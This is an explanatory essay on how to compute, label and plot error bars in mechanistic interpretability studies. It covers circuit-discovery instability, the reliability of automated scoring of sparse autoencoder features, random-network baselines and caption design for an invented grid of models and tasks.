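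The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and detects at least as many differences. For 15 comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/15, the next against 0.05/14, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Mandujano Reyes recommends first running a single test for any differences. A mixed model can estimate all the methods together, but the pairwise comparisons still need a correction.

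The difference between the two ablations has a p-value of 0.0032, which is strong evidence if the researcher planned only this comparison. With a Bonferroni correction, it would remain significant among up to 15 comparisons, but not among 32, one for each layer of a typical 8-billion-parameter model.

Researchers who test every layer often report only the best result, which is biased upward. If a method had no effect in any of 32 layers and the errors were independent, the largest of the 32 estimates would be about two standard errors above zero on average. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the layer on some of the data and estimating the effect on the rest. Kantamneni and colleagues chose among their probes on validation data for this reason. They note that picking the best of many autoencoders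 by test score could have made autoencoders appear to win.

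## Which sources of variation do these error bars leave out?

If the researcher had disabled the heads in the invented grid in a different way, every cell might have come out 3 points lower. The grand mean would then be 8 instead of 11, but the standard errors would stay the same because the differences between cells would not change. The spread of the results reflects only effects that differ between models, tasks or items, so it leaves out anything that shifts the whole grid together.

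Most interpretability grids hold several things constant that could cause such a shift.

| Held constant | What another study might do |
|---|---|
| Sample used to find the heads, circuit or direction | Draw other prompts from the same source |
| Prompt wording | Use another template for the same task |
| Type of ablation | Replace activations with zero, with their average, or with values from another prompt |
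| Metric | Score accuracy, or the probability of the correct token |
| Hyperparameters | Choose another circuit size or layer |
| Seed | Train the probe or autoencoder again |

Leaving out a source of variation matters most when the error bar is short. Suppose a new wording shifts all 20 cells together, with a standard deviation of 2 points. This adds 4 to each of the earlier variances and raises the standard error from 4.12 to 4.58 for new models and new tasks, from 1.41 to 2.45 for the same models on new tasks, and from 0.22 to 2.01 for the same models on the same tasks. Averaging over several wordings would reduce the added variance, but using more items, tasks or models would not.

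### Circuits as estimates

The error bar on each cell leaves out variation in the choice of ablated heads. The researcher probably found those heads with a sample of prompts and might have found others with a different sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) therefore treats a discovered circuit as an estimate with its own uncertainty.

Patching-based circuit discovery methods first measure the effect of a single edge, a connection between two components, on a single prompt. They replace what passes along the edge with its value from a corrupted version of the prompt and record how much the output changes. The average of this effect over a sample of prompts estimates the edge's average effect over all such prompts. A selection rule then builds the circuit, usually by keeping the edges with the largest estimates.

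When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Because the calculation was exact, this spread reflects real differences between prompts. If an edge's effects are roughly normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, they range from about 0 to 2 on most prompts, so the mean is a poor guide to the edge's effect on a particular prompt.

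Calculating each edge's effect exactly is too slow for most studies, so edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates it from a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the edge's activation. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but selecting the top edges amplifies the rest. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of half its mean, and the circuit has room for only one. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.07, and the weaker edge has the higher estimate 23% of the time. If the standard deviations equal the means, this happens 36% of the time. A circuit may have many such borderline edges.

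Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences by resampling the prompts 100 times with replacement and running the whole discovery procedure on each resample. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The experiments cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, matching a verb to its subject, and continuing a range of years with a later year.

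They compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average without the verb task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 |
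| Prompts paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The middle column gives the published averages. These are not quite comparable because the verb task has no paraphrases, so the last column uses only the combinations of model and task that appear in all three tests.

Resampling is meant to imitate drawing new datasets, so the first two rows should roughly agree if the new datasets had the same size and distribution as the original. On the name task, however, the circuits from resampled data in the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while those from new datasets disagreed on 15%. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits are more robust to shifts in the prompts than to sampling noise. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the datasets probably differ in some other way as well.

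The circuits also varied with the settings of the discovery method. Méloux and colleagues ran the method in seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama and measured each circuit's overlap with the most central of the seven. On the task with years, the lowest overlap was 0.09, although six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 19% or 20% of prompts. On the name task, the lowest overlap was 0.07, but those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence that circuits that match the model well are also unstable. On the verb task, no overlap was below 0.53.

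Méloux and colleagues distinguish two kinds of instability, variance and sensitivity to the method. Variance comes from having a finite sample of prompts, so more prompts reduce it. Sensitivity to the method comes from decisions such as how to corrupt the prompt or combine the scores, and it would remain even with unlimited prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

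For the invented grid, the equivalent test is to resample the prompts used to find the heads, find the heads again, and measure the loss on separate test items. The spread of the losses across resamples then includes the uncertainty about which heads to ablate. If the prompts come in clusters, the researcher should resample whole clusters.

### Better scores and different wordings

Some of the sampling noise comes from the approximation, so a better approximation can reduce it. A common version of EAP moves the input in K small steps from the corrupted prompt to the original one and measures the gradient $g_k$ at each step. If $a_k$ is the edge's activation at step k, the score is

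$$\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

Wu and colleagues point out that this gives every gradient the same weight, even if the activation barely changed during that step. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in activation during its own step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Suppose there are two steps, with gradients of 4 and 0, and the activation goes from 0 to 0.1 and then to 1. The old score is ½ × (4 + 0) = 2. The new score is 4 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.4, because most of the change in activation happened when the output no longer responded to it. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of several branches, the new score ranks them by how much freezing each one would change the output. The old score can get this ranking wrong.

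The comparison used four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, with four models and the same three kinds of task. Across samples, circuits found with CEAP overlapped about as much as those found with the older method, or more, and were comparably faithful to the full model.

Wording still has an effect even with a better score. Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on the verb task in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in a small Pythia model. In one case, an intervention based on another prompt's circuit should have encouraged plural verbs but encouraged singular ones.

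These results seem to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, probably because Méloux and colleagues found each circuit by averaging over a dataset that mixes templates. Such an average can be stable even if the model handles each template differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows how mixing can hide such differences. When given a mix of two tasks that a model handles through distinct mechanisms, existing methods returned a single circuit that combined both and was still faithful. The paper's remedy is to group examples with similar computation, then look for one circuit per group.

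### When a language model grades the features

Researchers often grade the features of a sparse autoencoder automatically. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and another tries to predict the feature's activity from that explanation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting scores are stable enough to compare autoencoder architectures.

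The study varied the text corpus, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the explanation, and the explanation's phrasing. It also tested three architectures for comparison. It aimed for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and used four metrics. Simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Detection tests whether the grader can pick out the texts that activate the feature, and fuzzing does the same for single tokens. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all fit the explanation.

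The table shows how much of the variance from these five sources each one accounts for, in percent, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Phrasing | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38, 39 | 50, 47 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Detection | 60, 46 | 20, 17 | 11, 9 | 8, 13 | 1, 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48, 29 | 11, 8 | 11, 6 | 29, 57 | 0, 0 |
| Purity | 24, 23 | 63, 62 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 |

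On all four metrics and in both models, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more variation than architecture did. The comparison favours the pipeline choices because it sets the sum of four components against a single one, and for detection in Apertus, architecture accounted for more variation than either explainer or phrasing. But in most rows the gap is far too large to be explained by the uneven comparison.

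To measure how consistently the pipeline scores individual features, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the numerator is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when a pipeline choice changes. An ICC of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and 0 means that the scores contain no stable information about the features. The correlation of 0.84 between two cells from the same model in the invented grid is an ICC as well, with models in place of features.

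With a new draw of example texts, the ICC for simulation in Pythia was −0.02, effectively zero. For detection it was 0.18, even though the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over five draws, so a stable average doesn't show that the metric is reliable. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict, or less. This matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose features for steering or closer study.

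The average simulation score varied widely between draws. In Pythia, the five draws gave averages of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. For the third draw, the standard error over about 240 features is 0.016, so a paper with only that draw could have reported 0.52 ± 0.03. The standard deviation of the five averages is 0.24, about 15 times that standard error.

Such large shifts are hard to explain by the choice of example texts alone. If each feature had its own independent draw, the differences would mostly cancel over 240 features. Something shared by all the features in a draw probably changed too, so the share of variance under "draw" may include an unidentified effect.

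A paper can avoid part of this problem by using the same pipeline for every architecture it compares, because a shift common to all of them cancels in the differences. This doesn't work when comparing scores from two papers with different pipelines. Even within one pipeline, the differences between architectures in this study were mostly small, and their direction depended on the metric.

Retraining the autoencoder is another source of variation, which this study did not test. Van der Ben and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features.

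### Thousands of defensible analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) crossed seven choices rather than changing one at a time: the discovery objective, ablation type, corrupted prompts, metric, threshold, prompt variant and seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was completing sentences with the right name.

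The question was whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same description of the model. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the circuit mainly lies and how many components it has. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses produce different statements. If $n_c$ of N analyses produce statement c, it is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

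For example, if six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late layers, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53.

Of 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit, and their flip rate was 0.73. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, described a large circuit mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28%, described a small circuit mainly in late layers. Mahale then compared only analyses that had one of the choices in common.

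| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.732 |
| Metric | 0.594 |
| Ablation type | 0.701 |
| Discovery objective | 0.702 |
| Threshold | 0.707 |
| Corrupted prompts | 0.709 |
| Prompt variant | 0.723 |
| Seed | 0.731 |

Fixing the metric removes the most disagreement, but still less than a fifth of it. Fixing the seed, which determines the prompts the analysis uses and so represents sampling error, removes almost none. A new sample may still change the result, but when six other choices vary, two analyses will often disagree whether or not they share a seed.

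The 0.73 figure also depends heavily on how the study defines disagreement. It counts circuit size as part of the statement, and circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was only 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits. Discovery is therefore more consistent than chance, but two analyses that find circuits of equal size still disagree more than a quarter of the time. Without the replication that Mahale planned on a Pythia model, the results cover only one small model on one task.

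### Should choices be averaged or shown as a range?

Random draws and analysis choices both make results vary, but combining them in one standard error can be misleading. Suppose the researcher repeats the invented grid with three types of ablation and gets grand means of 16, 11 and 6. Treating the three types as a random sample gives a standard error of 5/√3 = 2.89 and a 95% interval of 11 ± 12.4.

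Now suppose the researcher adds two slightly different ways of replacing activations with their average, and both give 11 again. The standard error falls to 1.58 and the interval narrows to 11 ± 4.4, but the results still range from 6 to 16. The researcher has learned almost nothing, because the new versions nearly duplicate an old one.

The standard error is misleading here because nobody draws ablation types at random from a population. The types also measure different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head writes, while replacing the output with its average keeps whatever is the same on every prompt. The average of 16, 11 and 6 therefore isn't the effect of any intervention. Mahale takes the same view of the 7,561 analyses, calling them a designed grid and calculating no p-values across them. The metrics weren't equally represented either, because one of the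 four accounted for 52% of the analyses that produced a circuit. A share such as 41% is thus not the probability that a real analyst would reach that conclusion.

Averaging makes more sense for interchangeable choices. Seeds, draws of example texts and, often, prompt wordings are interchangeable if the claim isn't about a particular one and the researcher could easily generate more. The researcher can then treat each as a random factor, estimate its variance component and reduce that component's contribution by averaging over several seeds, draws or wordings. Van der Ben and colleagues follow this division in their reliability analysis, treating draws as random but the corpora, explainers and phrasings as fixed.

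The division isn't always clear for wording. A researcher can average losses over many wordings to get the average loss, but shouldn't average edge scores to learn which circuit the model uses, since Wu and colleagues found that a model can use different circuits for different templates. Researchers also shouldn't average away a disagreement about direction, as in Noël's study, where the wording determined whether a score rose or fell with model size.

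A range can only grow as the researcher adds options, and a single bad analysis can stretch it. The researcher should decide which options are defensible before seeing the results, and give each result its own standard error. If the loss is positive under every defensible ablation, readers can rely on its sign even if they disagree about the best method.

### A narrow bar around an artefact

All the analyses can also agree and still be wrong, if they pick up something other than what the claim is about. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for how many there were.

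*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard wrote with Dirupo, argues that interpretability needs a similar check. The researcher applies the whole method to a network that lacks the mechanism in question, for example one with the same architecture but random weights. With B random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

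so 20 random networks are enough to reach 0.048.

In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, they did much better than chance but were not statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network's activations still carry information about which words a text contains, and a probe can use it. The result shows that beating chance is the wrong standard for a claim about what a model has learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers.

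An error bar on a probe's accuracy does not show how much of that accuracy comes from the model's training, and more data would not change this. Suppose a probe averages 75% accuracy over four models, with an across-model standard error of 0.5 points, and 74% over randomised versions of the same models. The interval around 75% easily excludes chance (50%), but the models' training accounts for only 1 point. The researcher should subtract each randomised model's accuracy from that of its trained version and calculate the standard error from the four differences.

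The right baseline depends on the claim. In another experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variance. With the embeddings kept and the later layers randomised, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that baseline, which is evidence that they add spatial information. A baseline with fully random weights would have tested whether the model as a whole has learned any spatial information.

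Each cell in the invented grid subtracts a baseline, the loss from ablating random heads, to remove the damage that disabling any heads would do. But the chosen heads might still matter for nearly everything the model does, in which case a large loss would be weak evidence that they have a special role in these tasks. Testing this would require other tasks where, if the claim is true, we should expect little or no loss.

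Comparison with a baseline also can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network in which units A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. The standard error for either circuit's accuracy would be zero, and no number of prompts can show which is right. A researcher can test the circuits by forcing A on while the input is off. The output turns on, which wouldn't happen if the circuit with only B were correct. Forcing B on rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving the circuit that contains both.

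## What should the figure and its caption show?

A correctly calculated error bar can still mislead, because many readers, including researchers, misjudge what the bars mean. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to adjust a figure on a website. The figure showed two means with error bars, which were either 95% confidence intervals or one standard error long on each side. The researchers adjusted it until they judged the difference between the means to be just statistically significant at the 5% level.

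R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012) reports how 473 respondents positioned two means to make them just significantly different. On average, they put the means too far apart when the error bars showed confidence intervals (p = 0.009) and too close together when the bars showed standard errors (p = 0.109). The results did not differ among the respondents' three disciplines.

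In large independent samples, 95% intervals that just touch correspond to p = 0.006, and standard error bars that just touch correspond to p = 0.16. The average placements are fairly close to these values, so many respondents may have put the bars roughly end to end, whatever the bars represented. At p = 0.05, 95% intervals overlap by a little more than half of one arm (Cumming, 2008, *Inference by eye*), while standard error bars are separated by a little less than one standard error. These rules hold only for independent means, and Belia and colleagues found that many respondents didn't realize that either.

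In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) studied a different mistake, confusing the uncertainty of an average with the variation between individual outcomes. They told 2,351 online participants about a game in which whoever slides a boulder further wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. The standard deviation of a single slide is 15.3 metres, so the special boulder wins only 57% of the time.

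Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, calculated from 1,000 slides of each boulder. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which contain about 95% of single slides and are about 32 (√1,000) times as wide. The table gives the average answers of participants who passed an attention check. The last row is for a player who only wants to maximise expected winnings.

| Interval in the figure | Estimated chance of winning | Willing to pay (Ice Dollars) |
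|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 86% | 80 |
| Prediction interval | 67% | 50 |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 |

Describing both intervals in the caption helped only partly. Participants who saw confidence intervals were still willing to pay 72 Ice Dollars, compared with 54 for those who saw prediction intervals. In a second experiment, participants were willing to pay 88 Ice Dollars after seeing confidence intervals, 70 after seeing the same intervals on an axis long enough to show single slides, 52 after seeing prediction intervals, and 49 after watching an animation of random single slides. *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) likewise reports that adding confidence intervals to a difference between means can make readers overestimate a treatment's effect even more. Later experiments found overestimates among medical professionals, data scientists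 and professors too.

In the invented grid, 11 ± 3.9 is the interval for the average number of points the same four models would lose on new tasks. A reader who sees it may expect a fifth model to lose between 7 and 15 points, but the prediction interval for a fifth model runs from −16.6 to 38.6. The boulder experiments are a reason to plot the individual models, although Hofman and colleagues tested intervals and animations rather than static plots of all the data points.

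### One standard error or a 95% interval?

In large samples, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean, so a one-standard-error bar is 51% as long. With four models, the interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side, and the bar is only 31% as long. For the grand mean, the one-standard-error bar runs from 7.1 to 14.9, which excludes zero, while the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 23.3, which includes it.

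Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that AI companies mostly plot one standard error, if they plot error bars at all, and advises readers to roughly double the length of the bars. Doubling works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but it isn't enough with four models, where it gives 11 ± 7.7, which still excludes zero. If the figure shows 95% intervals, readers don't need to know the multiplier.

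### Three papers from 2026

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether prompts from one task rely on the same components, and whether ablating a task's circuit hurts performance on that task more than on others. It covers six tasks and five models (two Gemma 2, two Llama 3.2 and one Qwen3). One figure shows how much more ablating a circuit reduces accuracy than ablating random components does, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. This is close to what the cells of the invented grid measure.

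The caption mentions "95% C.I.'s" without stating what varies. If the intervals reflect only the choice of the 200 test questions in each task, they support claims about the tested models. If they reflect the spread across the five models, the sample is equivalent to between 2.8 and 5 independent models, because two pairs are related. Readers need to know which, because Li and Subramani state a general conclusion about circuits.

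They plot another comparison more informatively, with a separate point for every model and task. For circuits made of single neurons and found with one of their two discovery methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit. A mean with an error bar would have hidden the exception, which was the task of completing a sentence with the right name, where ablating the task's own circuit left accuracy unchanged.

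In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used three models from different families to compare the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations with the direction that best steers the model toward it. Their main figure marks "one-standard-error plateaus", the sets of directions that score within one standard error of the best. The caption doesn't define that standard error. According to the text, they resampled the held-out test items within each model and kept all answers to one question together, so n is the number of questions or reviews, and the models are fixed. This matches their main claim, which they limit to "each model we test".

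They also report that probes kept more of their performance than steering directions did in 11 of 12 transfers between models. The 12 transfers cover the six ordered pairs of three models for each of two concepts. If the transfers were independent, a sign test would give p = 0.006. Sadeghi and Becker instead note that the pairs share models and describe the result as a tendency in the three models tested.

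In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues isolated a small component of common steering vectors and found that it pushes behaviour the wrong way on more than half of prompts in "all 36 tested conditions", which they describe as 3 models × 4 tasks × 3 layers. If the 36 conditions were independent, 36 successes would give a lower bound of 92% on the prevalence of the effect. But a claim about models rests on three successes out of three, which gives a lower bound of 37%.

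Azizi and colleagues print all 36 rates, so readers can see that the lowest is 53%. That rate comes from 100 prompts, and its 95% interval could extend almost 10 points to either side, so the component may not push most prompts the wrong way in that one condition.

### What a checklist can miss

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers that come without a completed checklist. One item asks whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about statistical significance. According to the guidelines, authors should

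- state which factors of variability the bars capture;
- explain the method of calculation and give the assumptions;
- make clear whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error;
- avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

An error bar of one standard error is acceptable if the authors label it as such. They may also answer "no" and give a reason, for example that it would take too much compute.

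Authors vary in how precisely they describe their error bars. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) justifies its "yes" answer by stating that the main plots show the mean ± 1.96 standard errors across 20 independent runs, which gives the reader the kind of bar, the unit and the number of units. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) is equally clear about its main plots, but offers error information for its benchmark tables only "where available".

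A caption can meet nearly all of these requirements even when the figure shows the wrong error bar. For the invented grid, the caption might read: "Mean over 20 model–task combinations. Bars show one standard error (s/√20), assuming normally distributed errors." This includes the source of variation, the formula, an assumption and the kind of bar, but the bar is the pooled standard error, which is wrong for this grid.

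A strict reviewer could object that the formula also assumes independence. But the NeurIPS checklist item on error bars gives only normality as an example of an assumption, and the checklist mentions independence under limitations. The error-bar item's examples of factors are the data split, the initialisation, a randomly drawn parameter and the overall run, not the choice of models or tasks. Another item requires claims to match how far the results can be expected to generalise. That is the right requirement for a grid of models and tasks, but an author can fill in this item and the one on error bars without comparing them.

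Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, considers these reporting rules misguided. The item was a single line in 2021, with random seeds as its example, and has since grown into the present list. Recht argues that nobody has shown that the rules improve papers, and that with a benchmark of 15 questions it is better to just look at the answers. This is good advice for a small grid, since 20 cells are more informative than one mean with an error bar. It isn't enough if the paper also makes a claim about models or tasks outside the grid, because readers can't judge from the cells alone how far to trust that claim.

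### Recurring mistakes and how to fix them

The most basic mistake is to leave error bars unlabelled. In the invented grid, a bar from 7.1 to 14.9 could show either one across-model standard error on each side of the mean or the 95% interval for the same four models on new tasks, since the two happen to agree to one decimal place. Readers can't rely on a convention to tell them which is meant. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of *Nature Methods* articles from 2012 in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation.

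A label can also be too vague. Arawjo gives the example of a chart whose bars Anthropic describes as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", so readers can't tell whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. A complete label states the kind of bar, which units vary and how many there are, as in "95% t interval, n = 5 tasks".

Multiplying models by tasks to get n causes a similar confusion. The author should write "4 models × 5 tasks" instead of "n = 20" and state which of the two numbers the error bar depends on.

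A short error bar calculated over seeds can make a result look more general than it is, because it leaves out the differences between tasks and models. The researcher should average over seeds for each combination of task and model, calculate the error bar from the spread across tasks or models, and mention the spread across seeds in the text.

Symmetric error bars can extend past the highest possible score. If a probe's mean accuracy is 99%, 98%, 97% and 86% in four models, the average is 95% and the 95% interval is 95 ± 9.6%, which extends to 104.6%. Cutting the bar at 100% removes the impossible values but hides the skew that caused them.

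One remedy is to convert each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), calculate the interval on that scale, and convert back. This gives 96.9%, with an interval from 82.7% to 99.5%. The centre has moved because the average log-odds isn't the log-odds of the average accuracy, so the caption has to mention the conversion. With only four models, plotting the four accuracies may be clearer. (The lower end of −1.3 in the invented grid needs no such correction, because a loss can be negative.)

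A mean can also hide effects of opposite sign. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer by 20 points on half of 1,000 prompts and raises it by 10 points on the other half. The average drop is 5 points and the standard deviation is 15, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 5 ± 0.9 points. More prompts would shorten the error bar, although no prompt has a drop near 5 points.

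*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum post, gives two examples from its author's own research. In one, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for completing sentences with the right name, but it was involved only when the repeated name was also the first to appear in the sentence. In the other, a steering vector's average effect increased smoothly with its strength, but a significant share of prompts moved the opposite way. This is common with steering vectors. Azizi and colleagues cite a study in which the standard kind of vector had the wrong effect on 30% to 50% of inputs.

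The post recommends reporting the variance next to the mean. A large variance can signal a problem, but it doesn't show whether the effects differ in sign or only in size. The share of prompts that move in each direction shows this more directly. The post warns that looking for the cause of a split in direction afterwards is risky, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing the prompts will eventually find one that seems to explain it.

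### A figure for the invented grid

In *Inference by Eye*, Cumming and Finch (2005) advise readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest. An author can help by plotting the models, the tasks and the grand mean separately, so that each bar has one meaning. The sketch below assumes that models A and B belong to one family and C and D to another. Each `o` is a task, each `#` is a mean, and the lines are 95% intervals.

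```
              -5        0         5         10        15        20        25
A (family 1)                                          o       o o o       o

|--------#--------|
B (family 1)                                  oo    o     oo

|------#------|
C (family 2)                  o       o o o       o
                               |--------#--------|
D (family 2)          oo    o     oo
                     |------#------|
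Grand mean           |------------------------#------------------------|
```

In print, the tasks would be faint points on the same line as the model mean, each family would have its own colour, and a vertical line would mark zero. Thin lines connecting each task's results across models would show whether the models find the same tasks hard. A suitable caption would be:

> The figure shows how much more accuracy models lose when the chosen heads are ablated than when random heads are ablated, in percentage points. Each small point is one model's result on one task, and each large point is a model's mean over the same five tasks. Bars on the model means are 95% t intervals for new tasks of this kind (n = 5 tasks). The bottom bar is a 95% t interval for new models on these five tasks (n = 4 models from two families) and assumes the models are independent. The difference is positive for 18 of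 the 20 model-task pairs. All results use one prompt wording and one type of ablation.

The colours let readers judge the assumption of independence. Each model in family 1 has a larger mean loss than either model in family 2. If family explains most of the difference, the study has only two independent observations, with means of 17 and 5, and the bottom bar is far too short. The last sentence of the caption mentions choices whose effect none of the bars include.

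Arawjo suggests drawing the 95% interval as a solid bar whose colour fades out toward the ends of the 99.9% interval, so that readers don't see a sharp boundary between plausible and impossible values. This works well for large samples, but with four models the 99.9% interval for the grand mean runs from −39 to 61, so the faded part would take up most of the figure.

The layout resembles the "SuperPlots" that Samuel Lord and colleagues proposed for cell biology in 2020. Biologists often measure many cells in each of a few repeated experiments, and cells from the same experiment tend to be similar. *The Perils of Advocacy* (2023), a set of teaching notes, describes a figure in which Lord and colleagues plot one dataset in several ways. The versions labelled "NOPE" and "STILL NOPE" treat every observation as independent and give tiny p-values. The version labelled "GOOD" uses the means of six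 experimental runs and gives a much larger p-value. An "EVEN BETTER" version also colours each observation by run.

*Mechanical forces stimulate Golgi export*, a cell biology paper, uses this format, with small pale symbols for individual cells, large outlined symbols for the means of biological replicates, and error bars for the standard error across replicates. N is the number of cells and n is the number of replicates, and the statistical tests use only n as the sample size. Interpretability papers could likewise use N for the number of grid cells and n for the number of models.

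When adapting the format, it is useful to draw lines connecting each task's results across models, because every task appears in every model, whereas a cell appears in only one experiment. Each model also needs its name on the plot, because a reader may care about a particular model, whereas biological replicates are meant to be interchangeable and don't need to be identified by day.

The text should then state one claim with its interval. Below, "loss" means the loss beyond what ablating random heads causes.

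| What the claim covers | Sentence in the text |
|---|---|
| These models and tasks | "The four models had a mean loss of 11.0 points on the five tasks (95% interval 10.6 to 11.4, from the choice of prompts)." |
| These models on new tasks | "On tasks of this kind, the four models have a mean loss of about 11 points (95% interval 7.1 to 14.9, n = 5 tasks)." |
| New models on these tasks | "The mean loss was 11 points, but four models are too few to establish a positive average in other models (95% interval −1.3 to 23.3)." |
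| New models and new tasks | "Allowing for the choice of both models and tasks, the 95% interval for the mean loss is −2.1 to 24.1." |
| How common the effect is | "All four models had a positive mean loss, which is compatible with a prevalence as low as 47% (one-sided 95% bound)." |
| Two ablations compared | "The first ablation cost 2.5 points more than the second on these tasks (95% interval 1.6 to 3.4, n = 4 paired differences)." |

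If the paper's main claim is about the same four models on new tasks, the bottom bar in the figure should instead run from 7.1 to 14.9, and the caption should change to match.

### Dozens of tasks

One objection is that this figure only works for small grids. Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models and 19 tasks would need 228 faint points, and the points for Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks would overlap too much to tell apart. Readers also have limited patience, and if they don't study the figure, it is no better than a misleading one.

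Most of the clutter in the figure comes from the tasks, which the author can summarise while still showing each model's mean. A box plot or density curve behind each mean shows the spread across many tasks in little space. Neither shows which tasks are unusual, so an appendix can include a heat map of every model's result on every task, with tasks sorted by their average. The author can also publish these results as a data file so that readers can calculate intervals for claims the paper doesn't make.

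Models need more care because there are usually few of them and each one can change the overall result a lot. With twelve models, a figure with one row per model is still readable. With 36, as in some of Da Silva and colleagues' steering experiments, the figure can use one row per family, with a small point for each model. If the effect changes with model size, a plot of model means against the logarithm of size, with a line for each family, is better than rows.

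A simple bar chart is reasonable when the claim covers only the tested grid and all the cells are similar. If some cells have the opposite sign, the reader needs to know that, and a simple bar chart hides it. If the figure has no room for a point for each cell, the caption can still give the count, as in "positive in 18 of 20 cells".
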